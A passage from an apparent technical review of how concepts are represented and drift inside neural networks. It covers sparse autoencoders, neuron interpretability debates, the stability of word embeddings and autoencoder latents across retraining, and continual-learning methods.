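The correlations in the recurrent network compare units one by one, so they do not separate coordinate drift from relational drift. The second network, an image classifier that learned 20 tasks of five classes each, allows a better comparison. Si and Qin used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the similarities between pairs of first-task images across stages of training. Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances, CKA ignores rotations, and it is 1 if the pattern of similarities stays the same.

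With replay, CKA in the last three of the network's four stages was 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while correlations between each image's old and new vectors fell substantially. Much, but not all, of the vectors' movement therefore preserved the relations between images. However, a CKA score below 1 is not proof of relational drift, since stretching one axis also lowers the score.

Si and Qin also added a penalty for moving the first task's hidden states, which is similar to training with fixed anchors. A stronger penalty reduced drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. Another method, which penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost froze the hidden states, and the network learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin used a very strong penalty here, so a milder one might do better. The penalties may also block useful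 changes other than drift, so the experiments do not show that drift itself helps learning.

### Changing only a few entries

A discrete codebook can also protect old learning by limiting which numbers each new example can change. *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model of the same name that classifies an image in four steps.

1. A pretrained encoder turns the image into a vector.
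2. Fixed random projections turn that vector into 256 short vectors, one for each of 256 codebooks.
3. Each codebook finds the nearest of its 4,096 keys and returns the value stored with it, a list of ten numbers with one for each class.
4. The model averages the 256 values and converts the result into class probabilities.

Träuble and colleagues placed the keys using unlabelled images from another dataset, then froze them. During training on the new task, each image changes only the values it retrieves. If images of cats and lorries retrieve different keys, training on lorries does not change the values for cats.

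The researchers trained the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes over each pair, no replay of earlier classes, and no signal that the classes had changed. The final accuracy matched that of training on all ten classes together. With one encoder, the model scored 77.3%, compared with 71% for SDMLP, the only other method the researchers knew of that worked under these conditions. With the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it scored 91.3%.

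Freezing the encoder does not explain the whole benefit, since linear probes and small networks on the same frozen encoders still forgot earlier classes severely. In those models, each new image could change weights that every class used. The codebooks prevented most of this forgetting by keeping updates local. Discreteness may not be essential, because SDMLP, which also confines learning to a few units per image but has no discrete keys, came within about six points of the codebooks.

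But the local updates work only because the encoder and keys stay fixed. If the encoder changed, an old image could retrieve different keys, whose values the model had learned for other images. Träuble and colleagues suggested but did not test ways to update the encoder and keys. The choice of encoder also had a large effect on accuracy. Final scores ranged from 62.5% to 91.3%, a gap nearly five times the lead over SDMLP.

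Images from different classes can share some of their 256 keys, so the keys did not give each class its own symbol either. When Träuble and colleagues reduced the number of keys per codebook to 256 or fewer, more classes shared keys, and learning the classes in sequence no longer matched learning them all together. Even with the full number of keys, the strong compression slightly reduced accuracy. The design protects old classes while a model learns new ones, but not when engineers replace the encoder.

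### From artificial features to large models

A single small network can disprove a general claim, such as that stable answers require stable hidden states, but it cannot show how often or how strongly the same effect occurs in a language model. For example, whether it helps the network for features to share dimensions depends on the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active, and researchers cannot measure that fraction for features they have not identified.

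The artificial tasks also differ from language in ways that affect the results. Elhage and colleagues mostly used independent features and trained the network to reconstruct all of them. In text, "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, and a language model only has to keep what helps it predict the next token. Experiments with independent features cannot reveal structural interference, the overlap between related concepts.

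In the discussion in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but they are much less certain that the geometry and the course of training they observed will carry over. They note that their model fits earlier observations, including the many polysemantic neurons in the first layers of language models. This fit is weak support, because rotated directions and chance collisions also produce polysemantic neurons. Stronger evidence has to come from the directions inside trained models.

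The sequential learning experiments cover only one kind of retraining, in which an existing network continues to learn. They do not measure how far concepts move when engineers retrain a large model from scratch or replace it with one that has a different architecture.

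## Overlap and structure measured inside trained models

In a large language model, researchers have to estimate the features and their directions together. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's hidden states. It rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, whose entries are called latents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

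The standard version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, has two parts. An encoder computes a strength for every latent from the hidden state x. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

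‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. The list of latents is often 16 to 64 times as long as the hidden state.

With the three directions 120 degrees apart, the hidden state (4, 0) equals the first direction at strength 4. It also equals the three directions at strengths 5, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Both descriptions are exact, but their total strengths are 4 and 7, so the penalty is lower for the one with a single active latent.

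The same penalty can favour the wrong features. In the earlier example, "written in French" at strength 5 and "mentions a dog" at strength 10 produced the hidden state (11, −2). Two latents that match those features have a total strength of 15, while one latent that points along (11, −2) needs a strength of only 11.2. If the two features often occur together in that proportion, the penalty favours a single latent for French texts about dogs, although the network stores two separate features.

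Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number for each hidden state, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number per hidden state across a batch.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that the researchers identified millions of features in one layer and changed the model's answers by changing the features' strengths. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. The experiment shows that the feature's direction affects the output, which a correlation between a latent and a topic would not show.

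Anthropic's paper on the work, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton and colleagues, also reports how much the method left out. The longest list had 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. The researchers found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

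These results don't measure how many features the model has or how much they overlap. Researchers choose the length of the list before training, and 34 million directions in a space with far fewer dimensions must overlap regardless of what the model does. The bridge experiment pushed the latent well beyond the strengths it reaches on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction in normal use. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged that a map of representations does not explain all of a model's calculations.

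### Controls with random parts

If good scores show that an autoencoder has found a model's features, an autoencoder with random parts should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of control autoencoder on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each had 73,728 latents for the hidden states' 2,304 dimensions. The first kind had a decoder with frozen random directions. The second had a frozen random encoder, which largely predetermined what activated each latent. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could change as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

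The interpretability test used 200 latents sampled from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, read up to 15 passages that strongly activated a latent and wrote a short description. A second copy used that description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of the 100 did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Another test trained a classifier to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant latent. The editing test replaced the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still output French as its language. The table gives the paper's main comparisons.

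| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the 0.79 in the first row, is less random than its name suggests, because a latent can learn a great deal while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Within this limit, it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at a right angle to that starting direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

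The stricter controls, which fully froze the decoder or encoder, performed worse. Their variance explained fell to 0.58 or 0.60, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But in one setting a frozen decoder matched full training at recognising concepts (both scored 0.70), and about 30% of the latents with a frozen random encoder scored above 0.7 on interpretability. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model uses, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a human concept by chance.

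Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial hidden states, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each hidden state by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched how the hidden states were made.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

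The artificial data lack the correlations found in language, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding them would only make the task harder. But their test may be harder than the real task in another respect. By the rule that interference grows as √(k/d), 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference of 0.45, while 160 in 2,304 dimensions, the setting for several of their Gemma tests, produce 0.26. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma. Still, TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions and that the other designs reconstructed the data well without finding them.

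### The cat-and-car neuron

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts.

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that paper, withdrew this reading. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron is one of several standard examples the field misread. Cats' faces and cars seen from the front share a pointed V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases test the V-shape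 description better than the original two, because a description invented to cover cats and cars could easily have failed on them.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay says the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. Whether that makes one concept or two depends on what information later layers require. They can use this neuron to detect that something pointed is present, but they require other neurons to tell a cat from a car.

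Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but by Cammarata's assessment 99 to 100% were in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. A smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features shared dimensions instead, but those features were independent by design, so no broader category could cover them.

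Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows during training like a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated concepts. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes another case, in which a neuron fired on "pr" and on strings from web addresses that looked random but, once decoded, were words with "pr".

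If Cammarata is right, much of the sharing within neurons resembles what Ivanov and colleagues call structural interference, and removing it would lose information.

### What the neuron audits counted

Cammarata sampled 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL at random and estimates that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction, but disagreement about what counts as one meaning could change the estimate much more.

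Cammarata counted poles instead of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be both positive and negative has two poles. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Counting poles gives a more favourable result than counting neurons, because a neuron that is positive for ships and negative for taxes has two unrelated jobs, while each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

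News reports compare these results with a figure of 1.7% from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on. The project used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

Predicting a neuron's activity is a different and stricter test than summarizing its main role. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages and steam engines. "The Titanic" is a fair summary of its main role, but it doesn't predict the neuron's response to steam engines. The GPT-2 XL audit therefore changed both the tools and the criterion, and the Qwen3 audit also changed the model and the unit of counting, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% cannot be used to measure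 how much more readable neurons have become, as thezvi also points out.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to the loose criterion. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports a further worry that partial descriptions of neurons cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it fires together with one for socks, and studying either neuron alone would not reveal this.

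In the essay, Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about the criterion, conceding that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on whether, for example, related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata argues that the reason things share a neuron matters more than the score. This reasonably answers the dispute over counting, but not the worry about completeness. Other researchers were harsher. According to the summary by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

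### Tests of the neurons' importance

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single causal role or one that greatly outweighed the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

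AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by experimenting on it. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Strong activations affected the model most and were the easiest to describe. This supports Cammarata's focus on them, but leaves weaker activations less well explained.

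inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes must each keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

They also dispute the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported keeping, because it omits a subnetwork that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that subnetwork raises the share kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. Larger models may well have narrower neurons, as Cammarata believes, but explaining a single prediction then involves more of them.

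### Readable neurons and the hidden state

Even if every neuron in a transformer represented exactly one concept, concepts could still overlap in the hidden state, which is a separate space with its own dimensions and axes. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron multiplies a fixed vector, its direction in that space, by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

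GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. By the Welch bound, at least one pair of the neurons' vectors must overlap by 0.025 or more. If the neurons write more than 1,600 different concepts to the hidden state, some of those concepts' directions must overlap, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

InceptionV1 differs because each layer passes its neurons' activations directly to the next. Its neurons are therefore the coordinates of its hidden state, so Cammarata's results are much more direct evidence about overlap there than in a language model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, calls neuron layers fairly sparse and tractable but expects the hidden state to need a different tool.

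The number of active neurons suggests that this overlap is far from random. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons contribute to a hidden state of 5,376 numbers on each token. If their contributions were equally strong, unrelated and all present at once, interference would be about √(286,000 / 5,376) = 7.3 times as large as the signal from any one of them, and no simple readout could recover them separately. The model makes good predictions, so either later layers must work without recovering each contribution separately, or many neurons must contribute to the same few concepts.

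In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

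Overlap between concepts also varies by layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to single features. A claim about whether language models superpose concepts therefore needs to specify the layer and whether it concerns neurons or the hidden state.

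### Hierarchies in a dense space

Dense vectors can encode some of the order that is explicit in symbol systems. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold for each feature direction. An item has an attribute if its value along that attribute's direction exceeds the threshold.

Suppose an item counts as an animal if its first number is above 1, and as able to fly if its second number is above 1. A robin at (3, 2) has both attributes, a dog at (3, 0) has only the first, and an aeroplane at (0, 3) has only the second. Flying animals occupy the region where the animal region and the flying region overlap. Because this overlap lies inside the animal region, "flying animal" is a subcategory of "animal" in the geometry, as it would be in a written hierarchy.

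A lattice orders concepts so that any two have a most general concept that falls under both and a most specific concept that covers both. For "animal" and "able to fly", the concept that falls under both is "flying animal". The study reports evidence of this structure in language models' embeddings for parts of WordNet, a hand-made hierarchy of English word meanings.

Such a result is easier to obtain in high-dimensional spaces. In d dimensions, a threshold along some direction can split d + 1 points in general position into any two groups. With 4,096 dimensions, some direction will therefore separate almost any arbitrary grouping of a few hundred words. Showing that a model has learned the order requires testing words that were not used to choose the directions. WordNet also supplies the concepts, so the method finds a known hierarchy in the vectors rather than deriving one from them.

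Translating concepts into an autoencoder's latents and back is a harder test. Suppose an autoencoder has latents for "animal" and "able to fly" but none for "bird". The nearest translation of "bird" is "flying animal", which includes bats and excludes penguins. In a June 2026 study, only 0.3% of human concepts were preserved after translation in both directions.

The model may still represent the other 99.7%. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, when some features were rare, most autoencoders missed over 90% of the directions known to be present. But the 0.3% result is a serious problem for using latents as a ready-made vocabulary, because a list that someone can label entry by entry may still fail to express the concepts that people already use.

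### Features with more than one dimension

Some features, such as the circular one for the days of the week, do not fit a single direction. Engels and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) tested whether models use such circles by changing the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models' answers to questions such as "what is two days from Monday?" changed accordingly.

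If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart (360 / 7), and adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. If a researcher treats the days as seven separate features, they appear to be in strong superposition, with seven directions in two dimensions and a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours. If the researcher treats them as one two-dimensional feature, there is no overlap. The measured superposition therefore depends on what counts as a feature. Giving each day its own symbol would remove the apparent overlap, but it would also remove the rotation used to add days.

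Objects can also take up several dimensions, as with a "rabbit" feature Balsam describes in vision models, which has the ears in one place and the face in another. In another case, the pattern of activity for a walking wolf moved with the animal. A fixed identifier for "wolf" could show which concept is present, but a program would need more symbols or numbers to record where the wolf is and how it is moving.

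## Concepts compared before and after retraining

Researchers first used word embeddings to measure how retraining changes concepts, because the models are small enough to train dozens of times. The usual test compares a word's nearest neighbours in two runs. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the space doesn't change a word's nearest neighbours, so the test ignores these simple changes in coordinates.

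### Neighbours that change between runs

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the New York Times, changing only the random choices, and compared the neighbours of "international". The three pairs of runs had three, four and five neighbours in common, so the word's stability averaged 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists. One run placed "philadelphia" and "chairwoman" nearby, and another placed "jazz" and "intensive" there.

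A rotation cannot produce such a change, so this is probably relational drift. The neighbour test cannot prove it, because stretching one axis also changes which words are closest, and a linear map can undo a stretch. The test can also exaggerate small movements. If a word's tenth and eleventh neighbours have cosines of 0.501 and 0.500, a change of 0.002 in either cosine can swap them.

The paper's averages by part of speech are lower still for many words: 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. These averages reflect more than the effect of the seed, because they also compare embeddings from different algorithms and texts, including news articles and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

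To look for causes, Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted stability from properties of the word, the text and the algorithm. Together, these properties explained 30.1% of the variation. Two embeddings agreed more when they were trained on the same kind of text, and GloVe was the most stable of the three algorithms. The regression gave the largest weights to where a word first appeared in the training text, which matters for word2vec because it learns from the text in order. Removing this property only reduced the share explained to 29.1%.

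Word frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) objects that most of the other factors, such as part of speech and corpus size, are related to frequency. A regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of properties that vary together, and a linear one can miss a curved relationship. The result therefore doesn't show that rare words are as stable as common ones. Wendlandt and colleagues' own plots show that rarer words are less stable and that stability varies widely among words of medium frequency.

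### Chance, order and missing documents

In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) ran experiments to separate three possible causes. They trained four embedding algorithms on six collections of court opinions, news articles and forum posts, with 50 runs per setting. The table shows the design for a collection of three documents, A, B and C.

| Setting | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | What differs between runs |
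|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A B C | A B C | A B C | The algorithm's random choices |
| Shuffled | A C B | B A C | C B A | Also the order of documents |
| Bootstrap | B A A | C A B | B B B | Also which documents are present |

A bootstrap run draws as many documents as the collection contains, but it can draw the same one repeatedly, so in a large collection each run leaves out about 37% of the documents. Sampling this way increased the variation in cosine similarity for all four algorithms, though less for PPMI.

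The closest neighbours of "pregnancy" in opinions from a US federal appeals court differed widely between runs of word2vec. In one run they were "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion", in another "trimester", "surgery" and "incarceration", and in a third "abdomen", "tenure" and "stepfather". No word appeared in the top ten of all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno list. Someone who saw only the first run might conclude that the judges mostly discussed abortion, while the second suggests cases about prisons.

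All the runs drew on the same five years of opinions, so the judges' use of the word had not changed. New neighbours after retraining on new data are therefore weak evidence that people have started using a word differently. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over many bootstrap runs, which gave stable results in every case they tested. Averaging works because chance effects partly cancel across runs, so it doesn't help when a single model is deployed.

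Court opinions are an unfavourable case because they average more than 2,000 words each, so leaving one out can remove a name or topic that appears many times in it and nowhere else. When GloVe was trained on a much larger collection of science forum posts, "selection" was the closest word to "evolution" in all seven listed runs. The words ranked below it still changed order, and one run had neither "human" nor "humans" in the top ten.

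The effect of corpus size depends on what else changes. Antoniak and Mimno found more variation when they cut a collection to a fifth of its size. The paper on medical embeddings cites studies in which small corpora on one topic gave more stable results than large general ones. These findings are compatible because a smaller sample of the same material contains fewer examples of each word, while words in a narrower corpus have fewer uses.

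The two 2018 studies also disagree about PPMI. Wendlandt and colleagues found it about as stable as GloVe and treated it as having no random component, whereas Antoniak and Mimno found its similarities the most variable of all the methods they compared. At least part of the difference arises because Antoniak and Mimno had removed a fixed random seed from the PPMI code. With a fixed seed, reruns on identical data give the same results, but adding one document to the corpus can still change them.

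Whether such changes matter depends on how a program uses the vectors. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures the percentage of predictions that change when a model for the same task uses a different embedding. This measure can detect changes that don't affect accuracy. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20%.

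### Retraining the tool that reads the model

In most seed studies of sparse autoencoders, researchers retrain only the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. Every hidden state is identical in both runs, so the model has neither coordinate drift nor relational drift. The retrained autoencoder can still assign a different set of latents to a hidden state, which is a form of reassignment.

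Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one run with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them when trained on Pythia-160M. For Llama 3 8B, which has about 50 times as many weights, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

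Retraining sometimes only renumbers a latent. Latent 14,931 in the first Pythia run and latent 5,456 in the second both responded to percent signs after numbers, and their cosine similarity was 0.75. An engineer who saved the old number could find the new one by matching latents between the runs. But latent 12,314 in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the second run responded to short strings inside longer words. Their cosine similarity was 0.10. A monitoring program that relied on latent 12,314 would have no good replacement for it in the second run.

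A language model could use the missing latent's description to recognise where the latent was active, with a score of 0.87, so the latent was not just noise. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared only once also scored well. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in the other eight.

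### Why the share ranges from 30% to 94%

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reported much higher agreement between runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In two runs on GPT-2, 94% of latents had a match. Shi and colleagues give the number of latents as 3,072. Leask and colleagues counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other run. They didn't require the encoder vectors to match, and several latents could share the same partner.

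The looser rule probably explains little of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share when they paired each latent with its most similar counterpart instead of one-to-one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of pairing in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that the resulting sets of matched latents were about 98% the same.

The type of autoencoder has a larger effect. Leask and colleagues used the standard version with a penalty on total activation strength, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Gerasimov and colleagues trained both types on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, a stricter test than finding it in one other run.

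| Study | Model and autoencoder | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, standard | 3,072 | 94% matched in another run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, standard | 16,384 | 81% stable across runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | 52% stable across runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK | About 32,000 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | About 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |

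The standard version is more stable, but it explained less of the variance in the hidden states than TopK (83% against 89%) in the table's two Gerasimov rows, which have about the same number of active latents. When both explained about 86% of the variance, the standard version still had a larger share of stable latents (76% against 62%), but it needed 91 active latents per token instead of 32.

The share in common also fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the Pythia autoencoders more latents (greater width) and changed nothing else. The Llama autoencoder had more latents in total but about the same number per dimension of the model. Since both the model and the total number of latents changed, the drop to 30% cannot be attributed to either one alone.

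Leask and colleagues show why adding latents to a sparse autoencoder can make what it learns less predictable. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and describe the same object with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combination latents, although the network has only six features. If there were thousands of possible combinations and too few latents to cover them, two runs could easily learn different ones.

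They found signs of such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, so much of their structure did not fit this description. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

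Replacing an autoencoder with a wider one can also add information that the narrower one missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768 latents. One of the unmatched latents responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. When a latent in one autoencoder has no match in another, the second may therefore lack some information, or the two may divide the same information differently.

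How consistent an autoencoder's features are across seeds also depends on what it is trained to preserve. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some autoencoders only to keep the language model's final predictions unchanged. According to Shi and colleagues, these learned different features with different seeds, whereas autoencoders that also had to reproduce the hidden states of later layers were stable. Matching only the predictions leaves the hidden states free to vary, which is also why equally accurate networks can have different hidden states.

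A high match can also come from the experimental design. Two runs that start with the same values and change little during training will agree whether or not they have found anything in the model. Paulo and Belrose point out that Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders all used the same random seed, which probably helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with a method advertised as stable, whose runs all started from the same directions. Its advantage disappeared when the runs started independently.

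### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to study the latents that don't recur across runs. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

The unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Switching off the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. Someone monitoring a broad concept therefore loses less to retraining than the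 share of unmatched latents suggests.

The directions of unstable latents also followed a pattern. Three latents from one run might lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three from another run might lie in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. But either set spans the plane and can reconstruct every point in it. Comparing the subspaces (here, the planes) would therefore reveal complete agreement that is missed when latents are compared one by one.

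Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread across the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the first group in nearly every run. Latents for the second group reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane they occupied was partly reproducible.

The evidence in GPT-2 is less clear because the unstable latents spread over a large region, equivalent to about 59 to 65% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some agreement between runs is unavoidable. In a more convincing test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked almost as well in other runs. Its F1 score, which combines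 missed cases and false alarms, was roughly 0.7 in those runs, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The researchers also built a new autoencoder from latents that had recurred across many runs. Brief further training brought its reconstruction of the hidden states about level with that of an ordinary autoencoder, but also made some of its latents less reproducible again. This suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

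When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across training runs, but many still received high scores for their descriptions. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a good description that an autoencoder has found structure the network learned. Neither shows that the network uses a latent's direction in its calculations.

### A new seed for the model itself

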